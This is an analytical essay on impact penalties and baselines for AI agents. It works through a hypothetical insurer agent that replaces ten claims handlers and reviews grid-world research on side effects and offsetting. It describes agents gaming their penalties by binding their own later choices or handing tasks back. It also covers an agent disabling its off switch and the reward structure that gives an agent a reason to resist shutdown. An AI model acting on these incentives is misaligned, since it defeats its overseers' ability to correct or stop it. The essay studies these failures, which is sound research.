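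The figure of 1.0 assumes that the company never refills a post. If it could instead hire replacements as soon as the agent stopped work, doing nothing for one quarter would refill all ten posts, and the agent would have to keep working to keep people out of them. The stepwise total would then be 5.5 again. This baseline stops counting a change only once the change would last without the agent, so the harder the handlers are to replace, the sooner it stops counting their loss.

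A designer could also choose a window between one quarter and the whole period. Naiff and Goel consider an agent that settles on a plan for a fixed number of steps and compares it with inaction from the start of that plan. If the insurer's agent planned a year at a time, the total would be 2.3, made up of 1.0 for each of the first two years and 0.3 for the last two quarters. With a window of five quarters, it would be 3.0. A similar reset could happen unintentionally, for example if the supplier replaced the agent with a newer version after five quarters and started a new baseline with the five remaining handlers.

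Handlers do not usually leave on the day software takes over their work. Suppose each gets two quarters' notice. In the quarter when the agent takes over, the handler is still employed whether or not the agent acts, so there is no deviation. The handler leaves two quarters later, but would do so even if the agent did nothing that quarter, so there is again no deviation. A plain stepwise baseline therefore gives a total of zero. The total is 3.6 against the starting state or inaction since the start, because the losses still count, though they begin two quarters late.

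Krakovna and colleagues deal with delayed effects by means of inaction rollouts. A rollout is a forecast of what happens if the agent does nothing from some point on. The method makes two of them, one from the state that the agent's action leads to and one from the state that would have followed if it had done nothing, and compares them step by step. For some quantity V, such as the share of posts the handlers hold, the rollout value of a state s is

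RV(s) = (1 − γ) · [V(s₀) + γ·V(s₁) + γ²·V(s₂) + …]

Here s₀ is s, s₁ is the state after one more step of inaction, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The penalty depends on the difference between the two rollout values.

If a handler leaves at once, the two forecasts differ by 0.1 at every step. With the factor 1 − γ, the discounted sum of these differences is 0.1 per post, so the total for all ten is still 1.0. With two quarters' notice, the forecasts differ only from the third term on, and the deviation is 0.1 × γ². For γ = 0.9 this gives 0.081 for each post and 0.81 for all ten, so the takeover registers again, slightly more weakly. A simpler version, which Krakovna and colleagues credit to Turner and colleagues, compares the rollouts at a single future step. With two quarters' notice and a comparison one quarter ahead, it would measure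 no deviation.

Rollouts register the loss when the agent sets it in motion, but they give the agent no reason to stop it afterwards. The usual example is a car that has to reach the far end of a straight road and, once it has accelerated, keeps its speed unless it brakes. Further along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. When the car accelerates, the rollout includes the collision, so the car is penalized immediately, whether or not it later brakes. Near the light, doing nothing means driving on, so hitting the pedestrian is now the default and adds no further penalty. Braking departs from that default and may well add to the penalty. Under the inaction baseline, the car would never have set off and the pedestrian would be unhurt, so the car has a reason to stop.

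The insurer's agent is in the same position during a notice period. Suppose a storm brings in a flood of claims while a handler is working out the notice, and the agent could have the notice withdrawn. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent has already incurred the 0.081, and saving the post would not reverse it. Under the inaction baseline, saving the post would avoid 0.1 in every remaining quarter. Krakovna and colleagues recommend running the default policy from the start for this sort of reason, even though the agent may then try to undo effects that were the point of its task. For the insurer, following that recommendation also brings back the rival system and the zero it can produce.

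### When doing nothing means unpaid claims

So far the model has counted only posts. Replacing people also makes the company depend on the agent, which changes what would happen if the agent did nothing. Ten people would still be handling claims if it did nothing in the first quarter, but nobody would be if it stopped after the tenth.

Researchers described this problem in cars before anyone considered it in offices. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, the penalty does not register it, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. Lindner and colleagues use a car on a highway to argue more generally that inaction is a safe default for a cleaning robot but not for a system that needs continuous control. The problem is worst for the stepwise baseline,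 which compares each action with letting go of the wheel at that step. Starting the comparison at deployment does not always help. If the agent takes the wheel from a person who is already driving, the car is moving in the initial state, and inaction from that point also ends in a crash.

The effect is visible at the insurer if we measure the share of valid claims that the company pays on time instead of the count of posts. Suppose that the agent and the remaining handlers together pay all of them, and that the claims in the agent's posts would go unpaid if it stopped for a quarter. Measured against the starting-state or inaction baseline, nothing has changed, provided the handlers would have stayed, because the handlers paid all the claims too. Under the stepwise baseline, the default in quarter t is that only 11 − t of the ten posts have anyone working in them.

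The result then depends on which differences the deviation measure counts. Krakovna and colleagues compare a version that counts only losses relative to the baseline, as relative reachability does, with one that counts differences in either direction, as attainable utility does. In the insurer's case, the company pays more claims than it would by default, so there is no loss and the first version gives zero in every quarter.

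Paying claims is good, but this baseline leaves a lot of room for bad work. After the tenth quarter, the default is that the company pays no claims at all. The agent could wrongly refuse a tenth of the valid claims, or half of them, and the company would still pay more than it would by default. As with the coffee in the car, the penalty can't register the refusals because the outcome in the baseline is already worse.

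If the penalty counts every difference from the baseline, the agent is penalized for its ordinary work of paying claims. The deviation rises by 0.1 each quarter, from 0 in the first to 0.9 in the tenth, for a total of 4.5, and is 1.0 in every quarter after that. The agent could avoid this penalty by not paying claims. Refusing a tenth of the valid claims would lower the deviation from 1.0 to 0.9. Krakovna and colleagues warn that counting every difference can get in the way of desirable change, but in this case it discourages the agent from keeping things as they are.

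Neither version records the people who left. Once the company depends on the agent, their absence is part of the default and is also why the default is so bad. The stepwise baseline is therefore least informative about an agent's conduct when the company has the fewest ways to check that conduct.

A company can also reach this stage before the agent does anything. If it dismisses all ten handlers in the week before deployment, the agent has no posts left to take, and the post count is zero under all three baselines. As in the case of the car that is already moving, the displacement happened before measurement began, even though the agent was the reason for it.

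Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a better default for the car would be to follow the road, but they add that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. For the insurer, the natural counterpart is an agent that keeps working in the posts it has and takes no new ones. Claims then get paid in the baseline, wrongful refusals register as losses, and each new post still counts for 0.1. This seems a clear improvement on inaction. But specifying this default requires knowing that the agent is there to process claims, and the default explicitly includes the posts already taken. Lindner and colleagues say that experts can sometimes design a safe default of this sort by hand, though it takes time and is not always feasible, and they regard the general problem as unsolved.

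The baseline could also be what people expected the agent to do. This works well for drivers, because everyone expects other cars to stay on the road. At the insurer, everyone expected the agent to take over the ten posts, since that was the request. The baseline would then include the whole takeover, and the total would be zero even if the handlers would otherwise have stayed for life. This formula would treat requested changes differently from others, as the argument for exemption needs, but the baseline would lack the independence from the task that the 2020 paper calls for.

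### Paying to restrict one's own choices

The stepwise baseline can also give an agent a reason to restrict its own later options. A decision-maker is dynamically inconsistent if it would give something up now to stop itself from choosing freely later. Designers normally want to avoid this, because an agent that disagrees with its own future choices will spend effort controlling them.

This problem arises with measures that depend on what the agent could do. It doesn't affect the post count, because the number of handlers still employed doesn't depend on the agent's options. Suppose instead that the deviation is the change in the share of the company's payments that the agent could make on its own authority in the current quarter. Each post adds authority over a tenth of the payments, so the stepwise total for the ten posts is 1.0.

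Now suppose that, before taking any post, the agent can set up a rule requiring a manager's signature on every payment it makes in the next ten quarters. It has no authority to lose yet, so the rule adds nothing to the penalty. While the rule is in force, taking over a post brings no new authority, so the deviation is zero each time. When the rule expires in the eleventh quarter, the agent gains authority over all the payments at once. This would happen even if it did nothing that quarter, so the deviation from the stepwise baseline is again zero. The total penalty falls from 1.0 to zero, but the agent ends up with the same authority as it would without the rule. It would therefore be willing to give up some task reward to get the rule.

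A manager might welcome ten quarters of signatures, even though the rule may not prevent anything the agent was going to do. If the agent was never going to make an improper payment, it acts the same with or without the rule, and only the comparison changes.

The inconsistency comes from measuring the best the agent could do with its available actions, so it can arise with the starting-state and inaction baselines as well as the stepwise one. In this example, the starting-state and inaction baselines would also register nothing while the rule lasted. But they would register the full 1.0 in every quarter after it expired, because they compare the agent's new authority with a world in which it has none. The agent escapes the penalty permanently only under the stepwise baseline.

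### The totals side by side

The table gives the unweighted totals over the ten quarters. "Loss of posts" is the share of posts lost relative to the baseline. In the rows on claims, the handlers would have stayed without the agent.

| Case | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of posts: handlers would have stayed | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| Loss of posts: one handler retires in the third quarter anyway | 5.5 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
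| Loss of posts: a rival would have taken them at the same pace | 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of posts: two quarters' notice, no rollouts | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Loss of posts: two quarters' notice, stepwise rollouts with γ = 0.9 | – | – | 0.81 |
| Loss of posts: company dismisses all ten before deployment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claims paid: counting losses only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claims paid: counting every difference | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |

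## How the penalty's weight lets the task through

A total of 5.5 or 1.0 means the takeover registers. Whether the penalty is large enough to change what the agent does depends on the reward the agent earns for each post and on the penalty weight β, both of which the ten-post model has left out so far.

### The agent pays for the task's own effects

Krakovna and colleagues penalize the agent even for intended effects, such as making an omelette, and rely on the task reward to outweigh the penalty. In their 2018 paper, they chose a penalty over a constraint, such as a rule that the agent must never make the starting state unreachable, because that rule would forbid the omelette however high its reward.

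Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give a very clear example of a task whose reward must outweigh the penalty for its own effect. In most of their grid worlds, the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. Their penalty is the attainable utility measure, applied to a set of randomly generated rewards. The agent can earn none of these rewards once the episode is over, so stepping onto the goal square incurs the full penalty, λ after scaling, and leaves the agent with 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never goes to the goal. The penalty applies even when nothing has gone wrong, and it would be just as large at the last step of the most careful route. Turner and colleagues used λ = 0.67 by default, which leaves the agent a third of its reward.

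### Ten posts at one point each

Let the insurer's agent earn 1 point for each post it takes over. Assume that it may skip a quarter, but can neither make up for it later nor hand a post back. With the starting-state baseline, a post taken in quarter k is missing for 11 − k quarters, counting the quarter in which it goes, and each of those costs 0.1β. The agent gains by taking the post only if

0.1β(11 − k) < 1, or β < 10 / (11 − k)

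The agent gains from taking the first post only if β is below 1, and from taking the last only if β is below 10. At β = 2, the penalties for the posts in quarters 7 to 10 are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so the agent takes these four and keeps 2 of its 4 points. The penalty for the post in quarter 6 is exactly 1, so the agent is indifferent between taking it and not.

With the stepwise baseline, each post adds a penalty of 0.1β once. All ten posts are worth taking if β is below 10, and none if it is above 10. The table shows how many posts the agent takes if it does nothing whenever it is indifferent.

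| β | Starting-state baseline | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent acted when indifferent, it would take one more post under the starting-state baseline at β = 1, 2, 5 and 10, and all ten posts under the stepwise baseline at β = 10.

If the handlers would otherwise have stayed, the inaction baseline gives the same results as the starting state. If a rival would have taken the posts at the same pace, the deviation is zero, so β has no effect. The deviation is also zero under a plain stepwise baseline if the agent gives two quarters' notice. With rollouts and γ = 0.9, the penalty for giving notice is 0.081β per post, so the agent stops only when β passes about 12.3. An agent that gives notice therefore continues at a somewhat higher β than one that replaces people on the spot.

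Between β = 1 and β = 10, the starting-state baseline seems to restrain the takeover. But suppose the schedule assigns a particular handler to each quarter. At β = 2, the first six handlers keep their jobs, regardless of their work or the company's need for them, because their quarters come early, when the penalty would count a lost post for longer.

The restraint also disappears if the agent can catch up on skipped quarters. It would then wait until the tenth quarter and take all ten posts at once, with a penalty of 0.1β for each. At β = 2 this leaves it with 8 points instead of 2, so the penalty delays the handlers' replacement without preventing any of it. Waiting helps because the penalty is counted only through the tenth quarter. If it were counted forever and the agent discounted each later quarter by a factor γ, the total penalty for a post would be 0.1β / (1 − γ), valued at the time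 the post was lost, whenever that was. Waiting would no longer help, and the agent would take all ten posts if β were below 10(1 − γ) and none if it were above. For γ = 0.9 that threshold is 1.

All these thresholds scale with the reward. If the insurer gave 3 points per post, each threshold would be three times as high. Lindner and colleagues note that the weight generally has to convert units of deviation into units of reward, so a value of β means little unless the reward is also known. A principal who wants the takeover more, and raises the reward to match, makes the penalty relatively weaker without changing β.

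Turner and colleagues suggest reading the penalty weight λ, loosely, as the designer's belief about how far the specified reward may be wrong. On that reading, an explicit request is a reason to lower λ, at least for the part of the task that the principal spelled out. For example, if an insurer writes "replace the claims team", there is little doubt that it wants those jobs taken over.

### How researchers chose the weight

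In the 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues gave each grid world a second score that the agent could not observe. This hidden score represented the designer's true preferences, so it measured both whether the agent reached its objective and whether it did so safely. For each penalty in each world, they tried weights β of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300, and kept the one that gave the highest hidden score over the last 100 of 10,000 training episodes.

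In one of these worlds, the Box environment, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest path pushes the box down into a corner, where it is stuck for good. A slightly longer path pushes it to the right. Both pushes are irreversible in the strict sense, because even if the agent pushes the box back from the right, the agent ends up on the other side of it. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. On a scale where 0 is the unsafe path and 1 the safe one, an agent without a penalty scored 0. With relative reachability or attainable utility, the agent scored close to 1 for all three baselines. With the measure that records only whether the agent can still return to the baseline state, it scored 0 for all three.

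That zero was the result at the best weight the search found. No β from 0.1 to 300 helped, because the measure gives its maximum value for a push in either direction. A similar failure occurred in a world where the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reached the goal. With the inaction baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility did not stop the agent from disabling the switch when they counted only losses of ability. Staying switched on is a gain, so β had no loss to multiply.

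Turner and colleagues also gave the agent a hidden score, with 1 point for reaching the goal and −2 for causing the side effect that each world was built to test. In a world with a crate that could get stuck in a corner, the agent began to cause the side effect when the penalty's weight, λ, was small. The researchers concluded that a designer can seemingly start with a high weight and lower it until the agent becomes effective, which reduces the risk of deploying one that is not cautious enough.

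In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues instead chose the highest β that still let the agent complete its task. They tried a grid of values from 0.3 to 1,000. They counted the task as complete if the agent earned the full reward, or at least 90% of it for agents that estimated future tasks with a neural network. In worlds without chance events, their reward for future tasks gives the same incentives as a relative reachability penalty.

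They tested the method in a room with a vase on the shortest path, in the Box environment, and in two versions of the puzzle game Sokoban. In the Sokoban versions, the agent must collect two or three coins with boxes in the way, and it can reach them faster by pushing boxes into positions where they can no longer be moved. The coins disappear once collected, so the task itself requires irreversible changes. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode over the last 1,000 episodes.

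| Extra reward | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the starting state | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| For future tasks, neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory on three coins. An agent rewarded only for being able to return loses that reward when it collects the first coin, so it has no reason to go around the boxes. The future-task agent also loses some reward for each coin, but it still has a reason to go around the boxes.

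Of these experiments, the coin worlds most resemble the insurer's request, since both tasks require lasting changes. But the handlers' posts correspond to the coins, not the boxes. The penalty kept the agent from damaging the boxes, which the task did not require it to do, while β was chosen so that the agent would still collect the coins.

In the ten-post model, the 2020 rule gives full displacement under either baseline. The full reward is 10 points, so the rule requires a weight at which the agent takes all ten posts, which is β below 1 for the starting-state baseline and below 10 for the stepwise baseline. If the agent does nothing when indifferent, the values on the grid would be 0.3 and 3. The 90% standard, a tolerance meant for neural networks, hardly changes this. With the starting-state baseline it would allow β = 1, at which the agent takes nine posts and one handler keeps the job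 scheduled for displacement in the first quarter.

The weight chosen by the 2018 rule depends on the hidden score. If that score counts each post taken over as a success, the search settles on a weight that lets the agent take over all ten. If it instead resembles the score in *Conservative Agency*, with 1 point for each post taken over and −2 for the handler's loss of it, every takeover scores −1 and the best weight is one that stops the agent altogether. The weight therefore follows from a judgment about displacement that somebody made before the tuning began. In a grid world, the designers can make that judgment themselves because they built the world to have a right answer.

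### Why a larger weight does not help

Someone who finds the result too permissive might raise β. Armstrong and Levinstein consider tuning in the other direction, starting with a weight so large that the AI does nothing and lowering it until the AI becomes useful. They do not think this is especially safe, because a designer might lower the weight a million times with no effect and then, with the next step, skip the useful range and make the AI dangerous. Lindner and colleagues add that tuning with any fixed step size can miss the right value.

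Under the stepwise baseline, adjusting β in smaller steps would not help the insurer, because the agent takes no posts at β = 10.1 and ten at β = 9.9, with no useful range between them. Armstrong and Levinstein also allow that there may be no useful range. Even the news that an AI had done something, they point out, might spread and affect economic policy or the development of AI, in which case any useful action would have a large impact and no weight would be safe. At the insurer, the range is missing because the ten posts are both the task and the impact.

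A cap on total deviation would be more flexible here than a weight. Lindner and colleagues explain that a weight can be seen as equivalent to some constraint, because both lead the agent to the same solution. With the starting-state baseline, β = 2 works like a cap of 1.0, the total deviation for the last four posts. With the stepwise baseline, a manager who wanted five handlers to stay could set a cap of 0.5, but no β would ensure that result, because the agent would take all the posts or none, except at β = 10, where it has no preference.

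A deeper difficulty is that the weight β sorts changes by how much reward they earn per unit of deviation. When an agent can make or omit each change separately, it makes those that earn more than β. This works if unwanted changes earn little. In the example of the vase and the eggs, any weight between 1/3 and 10/3 protects the vase and still allows the omelette, because breaking the vase gains the agent little. But the changes people object to may not be the ones that earn least.

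Lindner and colleagues show this with a chemical plant. An AI system controls the plant and earns reward in proportion to its output. It can choose among reactions that produce different mixtures of waste, and the penalty depends on the mass of waste released compared with a plant that is not running. Some of the waste is harmless, such as oxygen, and some is toxic. Suppose one reaction earns 10 points and releases 2 tonnes of mostly toxic waste, while another earns the same and releases 6 tonnes of oxygen. If the penalty has weight λ, the agent's net reward is 10 − 2λ for the toxic reaction and 10 − 6λ for the harmless one. The agent prefers the toxic reaction to the harmless one at every positive λ, by a margin that grows with λ, and above λ = 5 it shuts the plant down.

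Something similar can happen inside the insurer's request. Suppose one of the ten handlers is the only person in the company who can assess flood damage, and another spends the day copying figures between two systems. The managers would have kept the flood expert if they had thought about it. Each post earns the agent 1 point and adds 0.1 to the deviation, so under the stepwise baseline the agent treats the two posts alike at every penalty weight. Under the starting-state baseline, the post scheduled earlier is more likely to stay. To protect the expert, someone has to give that post more deviation or less reward than the others, which requires knowing which posts matter.

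### Choosing the less displacing method

A defender of impact penalties can reply that they were never meant to prevent the task. A penalty can still make the agent prefer the less disruptive of two ways to do a task, as it did with the box. The 2020 rule makes good sense for this purpose, because it pushes the agent as hard as possible toward the less disruptive method while still letting it finish.

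The insurer's agent might have such a choice. Suppose the deviation now counts every post in the company, still at 0.1 each, with the stepwise baseline. The agent can convert all the claims files to a format of its own, which lets it work faster and earn the full 10 points. But two people in the complaints department can't read the new format, so they lose their posts too. If the agent keeps the old format, the work takes a little longer and it earns 9.5 points.

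| Method | Posts lost | Task reward | Deviation | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New file format | 12 | 10 | 1.2 | 10 − 1.2β |
| Old file format | 10 | 9.5 | 1.0 | 9.5 − β |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The old format is better for the agent once β exceeds 2.5, and it remains better than doing nothing until β reaches 9.5. Any weight between these values saves the two posts in complaints, which nobody had asked the agent to touch. The designer gets this benefit without having to foresee the problem with the files, but the ten handlers are replaced whichever format the agent uses.

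Even this benefit depends on how the designer applies the tuning rule. If the agent must earn the full 10 points, β has to stay below 2.5 and the two extra posts are lost. If 90% is enough, β can rise to almost 9.5, which is high enough to save them. The choice between full and partial reward did not arise in the 2020 grid worlds, where reaching the goal earned 1 point by either route. In a business, though, the more careful method usually earns less reward, and a designer who insists on full reward may leave the penalty too weak to make the agent choose that method.

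The penalty also has to differ between the two methods. If it counted only claims handlers' posts, both methods would have a deviation of 1.0, and the agent would choose the new format at any weight below 10.

### The weight in agents built on language models

*Small agents should know what their tools do* notes in its review of earlier work that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents by evaluating finished agents. In such evaluations, a separate test for harm replaces the weighted penalty. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test for coding agents, pairs each task's original correctness test with a harm test and counts the cases in which the agent both completes the task and causes the harm. Success at the task cannot make up for failing the harm test. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) also looks for damage that the usual test of the finished task cannot detect, and found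 unintended changes to the code in up to 59.33% of cases.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counts only side effects that the user did not authorize. Across 201 office tasks and 11 frontier models, agents caused unauthorized side effects in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. By this standard, replacing the handlers would not count, because the insurer authorized it. A harm test could count it only if somebody decided beforehand that losing a job is a harm, and then every successful takeover would fail the test.

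Some recent training methods do subtract a penalty. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) penalizes an agent each time it breaks a handwritten rule, for example by issuing a destructive command or acting before verifying a precondition. In a test on shell commands with a small model, the penalty reduced violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. The agent solved about 10% of tasks with the penalty and 12% without it, a difference within the noise. Success was so low in both cases that the test gives little indication of how the method would affect a highly capable agent.

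Li and Shi's advice on the balance is close to that of the grid-world papers. The task reward must remain the main influence on the agent, because in every run with the penalty alone, the agent learned to do nothing and its task success fell to zero. Li and Shi also restrict the penalty to rules that are "outcome-neutral", meaning that the agent can solve the task whether or not it obeys them. A rule against the loss of the handlers' posts cannot meet this condition, because that loss is the outcome of the task. A rule that a manager must approve each dismissal could meet it, so a penalty of this kind might govern how the agent takes over the posts.

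Two other designs prevent any conflict between penalty and task. *RoboHarness-RL* (2026), which trains robot controllers built on vision-language models, caps its penalty at half the reward for success, so a successful attempt always ranks above a failed one. It penalizes stalling rather than side effects, but a side-effect penalty with the same cap could never make a failed takeover score better than a completed one. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025), which concerns reinforcement-learning agents without language models, gives zero weight to the variables a skill is meant to control and penalizes changes to all others. If the ten posts were the target variables, their loss would add nothing to the penalty.

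Overman and Bayati adjust the weight during use, raising it after a harmful outcome and lowering it otherwise. The ten posts would therefore raise it only if somebody had classed their loss as harmful.

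## Exempting what follows from a completed task

The thresholds for β assumed that the agent could not hand a post back. If it can, it may take a post, collect the reward and then return the post to lower its penalty. Researchers call this offsetting, meaning that an agent undoes the results of its own earlier actions to get back to the baseline. They regard offsetting as a fault when it undoes the task itself, and have proposed several repairs. At the insurer, though, undoing the task would put people back in their posts.

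### Saving a vase and putting it back

Krakovna and colleagues built a grid world for this behavior in the 2018 paper. The agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks, and the episode lasts 20 steps. Under the inaction baseline, nobody saves the vase and it breaks, so an intact vase still counts as a deviation after the rescue. Once the agent has collected its 50 points, it can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

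An agent without a penalty scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 is the desired behavior, so the penalty created the problem. The table shows which penalized agents put the vase back. A discounted measure treats a state as less reachable the more steps it takes to get there, while an undiscounted one records only whether the agent can get there.

| Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise |
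|---|---|---|---|
| Return to baseline state, discounted | No | Yes | No |
| Return to baseline state, undiscounted | No | No | No |
| Relative reachability, losses only, discounted | No | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability, losses only, undiscounted | No | No | No |
| Relative reachability, any difference | No | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, losses only | No | Sometimes | No |
| Attainable utility, any difference | No | Yes | No |

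The two undiscounted exceptions under the inaction baseline occur because the agent can always put the vase back. Taking it off the belt therefore makes nothing unreachable, so there is no penalty to offset. Krakovna and colleagues think the "sometimes" probably arose because the learning process had not settled.

Turner and colleagues ran a similar test. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which also reports the results, attributes the failures of relative reachability and one version of attainable utility to the inaction baseline. The versions of attainable utility with starting-state and stepwise baselines passed.

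The starting-state baseline's good result with the vase does not extend to the insurer. The vase is intact at the start and the task is to keep it intact, so breaking it would take the agent further from the baseline. Turner and colleagues mention a factory robot that should not build a car and immediately take it apart. Building a car changes the starting state, as does taking over a post, so an agent with this baseline would have a reason to reverse either.

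### Handing back a post

Suppose a post stays with the agent until the agent hands it back, and the company then fills it at once. The agent still earns 1 point when it takes a post. The deviation is now 0.1 for each particular post that a person would hold in the baseline but does not actually hold. If the agent keeps every post, the totals are the same as before. With a plain headcount under the stepwise baseline, an agent could return one post in the same quarter it took another, and the two changes would cancel.

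If the agent takes one post a quarter and returns each after one quarter, only one post is missing at any time. With the starting-state baseline, the total deviation falls from 5.5 to 1.0. The agent scores 10 − β points, compared with 10 − 5.5β if it keeps the posts, so returning them is better at every positive β. At β = 2 it takes all ten posts in turn and scores 8 points, whereas the agent that could not return posts took four and scored 2. The inaction baseline gives the same figures if the handlers would otherwise have stayed.

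The insurer would call this a failure, since it rewarded the agent for taking over ten posts and the agent holds only one. Some of the handlers would be relieved. But the measure counts posts, so the penalty would fall by the same amount whether the company gave a returned post to its original handler or to a stranger.

### The stepwise baseline and the open door

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent offsetting. It penalizes each change only once, so an agent that takes a post incurs 0.1β whether it keeps the post or gives it back a quarter later. If the measure counts differences in either direction, giving the post back adds another 0.1β, so the agent has a reason to refuse to return it.

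Keeping all ten posts permanently gives a total of 1.0, the same total that returning every post after one quarter gave under the starting-state baseline.

Turner and colleagues explain that each baseline rests on an assumption about how the world comes to suit people's goals. For the stepwise baseline, the assumption is that people and other processes keep rearranging the world in response to what the agent does. The handlers would respond by looking for other work or retiring early. It is less clear that the result would suit them, but it becomes part of the baseline either way.

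The stepwise baseline also prevents offsetting that designers want. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that must open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. As with the car and the pedestrian, once the agent has opened the door, the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to prevent this, but the inaction baseline gives it one.

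Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt are both offsetting. Lindner and colleagues criticize existing baselines for either allowing both or preventing both. The other three repairs try to allow the first and prevent the second.

### Rewarding every state in which the task is done

Krakovna and colleagues suggest keeping the inaction baseline and changing the task reward. The agent would earn reward in every state where the task is complete, for example 1 point for each step that the vase is intact. Putting the vase back on the belt would then forfeit later reward. They think it is reasonable to expect a task reward to cover the effects that belong to the task.

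At the insurer, the agent would earn a reward for every quarter in which it holds a post. Write w for the reward per post per quarter. Under the starting-state baseline, holding a post costs 0.1β a quarter, so the agent keeps it if

w > 0.1β

With β = 2 and w = 0.3, the agent takes every post on schedule and returns none. It holds the ten posts for a total of 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 quarters, which bring 16.5 points of reward and 11 points of penalty. At the same β, the agent that earned 1 point per post and could not return any left six handlers in their jobs. Those six now lose their jobs partly because early takeovers earn more. The first post brings 3 points over the ten quarters, while the last brings only 0.3.

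Lindner and colleagues have three objections to this repair. One is that states in which the task is done can still have bad side effects, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent pursue those states anyway. Suppose each takeover leads the company to stop home visits in one district, which adds 0.04 to the deviation every quarter. At β = 2, the penalty for holding a post rises from 0.2 to 0.28 a quarter, still less than 0.3, so the agent goes ahead. If it could restore the visits and keep the post, it would gain by doing so, so the objection concerns harms that the agent cannot separate from the finished task.

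They also point out that tasks without a distinct goal state bring in reward at various times, as claims processing would.

Finally, an agent that keeps earning points after it finishes its task has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. In the example, the agent with all ten posts earns 3 points a quarter and loses 2 to the penalty, so it gains 1 point for every further quarter it stays on. This objection matters most for the handlers, because the company would probably have to switch the agent off before giving them their posts back.

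### Restarting the baseline when reward arrives

A designer could instead leave the reward alone and restart the inaction baseline from the current state each time the agent receives a task reward. When the agent earns its 50 points, the vase is off the belt, and it stays off in the new baseline, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

This repair also gives the agent a reason to close the door, provided that it receives no reward until it reaches the shop. Until then, the door is still shut in the baseline, so the agent gains by closing it on the way out. Small rewards for progress along the way would remove that reason, because each would restart the baseline with the door open.

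At the insurer, the size of the penalty would depend on when the reward arrives. The table assumes that the new baseline applies from the following quarter and that the agent keeps every post.

| When the agent receives its reward | Total deviation |
|---|---|
| After each post | 1.0 |
| After the fifth and tenth posts | 3.0 |
| After the tenth post only | 5.5 |

Rewarding the agent ten times instead of once cuts the total penalty by more than four fifths, even though the same people leave on the same dates. After the last reward, the baseline includes no handlers, so the empty posts add nothing more to the penalty however long they stay empty. A reward is reasonable evidence that the company is content with the change so far, but not that the handlers are.

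### Leaving the goal's consequences alone

Lindner and colleagues propose using their causal definition of a task's consequences to separate the two kinds of offsetting. The agent would not be allowed to undo the consequences of the goal state, such as the vase staying whole, but could reverse anything else, including instrumental steps such as opening the door.

If the insurer asks the agent to replace the claims team, the loss of those jobs is part of the goal state, so it falls on neither side of this division. An agent that reversed it would no longer have done the task. The lower wage bill and the handlers' search for work are among the consequences of that state, and under the rule the agent should leave them alone.

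If the insurer asks for claims processing at half the cost, the job losses come before the saving, just as opening the door comes before reaching the shop, so the rule allows the agent to reverse them. The agent remains at the shop after the door closes, but the saving lasts only while the posts stay empty. An effect can be a means to a goal and also something the goal permanently depends on. The agent could restore the posts without losing reward only if the insurer checked its costs once, say at the end of the year. It could then rehire everyone in January, which is the same trick as with the vase, except that the rule now permits it.

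Some effects of the takeover do resemble the door. Suppose the agent locks the complaints department out of the claims files while it copies them. It can unlock the files afterwards and still keep the ten posts. An inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to unlock them, which benefits the complaints staff.

The division also goes wrong when undoing a consequence would help people. Suppose the deviation counts displaced handlers who are out of work, at 0.1 per person per quarter. With β = 2 and a baseline of inaction since the start, a handler who loses a post in the seventh quarter and finds no other work adds 0.8 to the penalty by the end of the tenth. The agent would give up almost 0.8 points of task reward to find that person another job immediately. The causal rule removes this incentive because the handler's unemployment follows from the completed task. The stepwise baseline and a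 baseline that restarts with each reward also provide no incentive to help someone whose unemployment is already part of the default. Rewarding every state in which the task is done preserves the incentive, since the agent can keep the post and still lower its penalty by finding the handler work.

### The cancer cure and the pink car

The entry *low impact*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky created, treats the same problem on a larger scale. An agent asked to cure cancer with as little impact as possible might notice that the cure lowers the world's death rate, and kill enough people to bring it back up. An agent asked to paint cars pink might obscure people's vision so that nobody notices the new color. In both cases the agent would undo a consequence that was the point of the request, or at least an expected result of it.

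Yudkowsky objects that the obvious remedy, exempting everything that follows from the completed task, allows too much. If the agent paints the cars with self-replicating nanomachines, their further replication also follows from the cars having become pink. People would accept the neighbors' surprise but not the spreading nanomachines, and an agent would need to know what people value to make that distinction. Designers turned to low impact in the hope that the agent would not need that knowledge.

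Yudkowsky considers whether the typicality of a consequence could be used in place of its value. Most ways of painting a car pink lead people to notice the car, and only a few lead to runaway machines. But typical consequences can be bad. When an agent shuts down a nuclear plant, its operators want it to err on the side of preventing a release of radioactivity, regardless of how much a typical shutdown releases.

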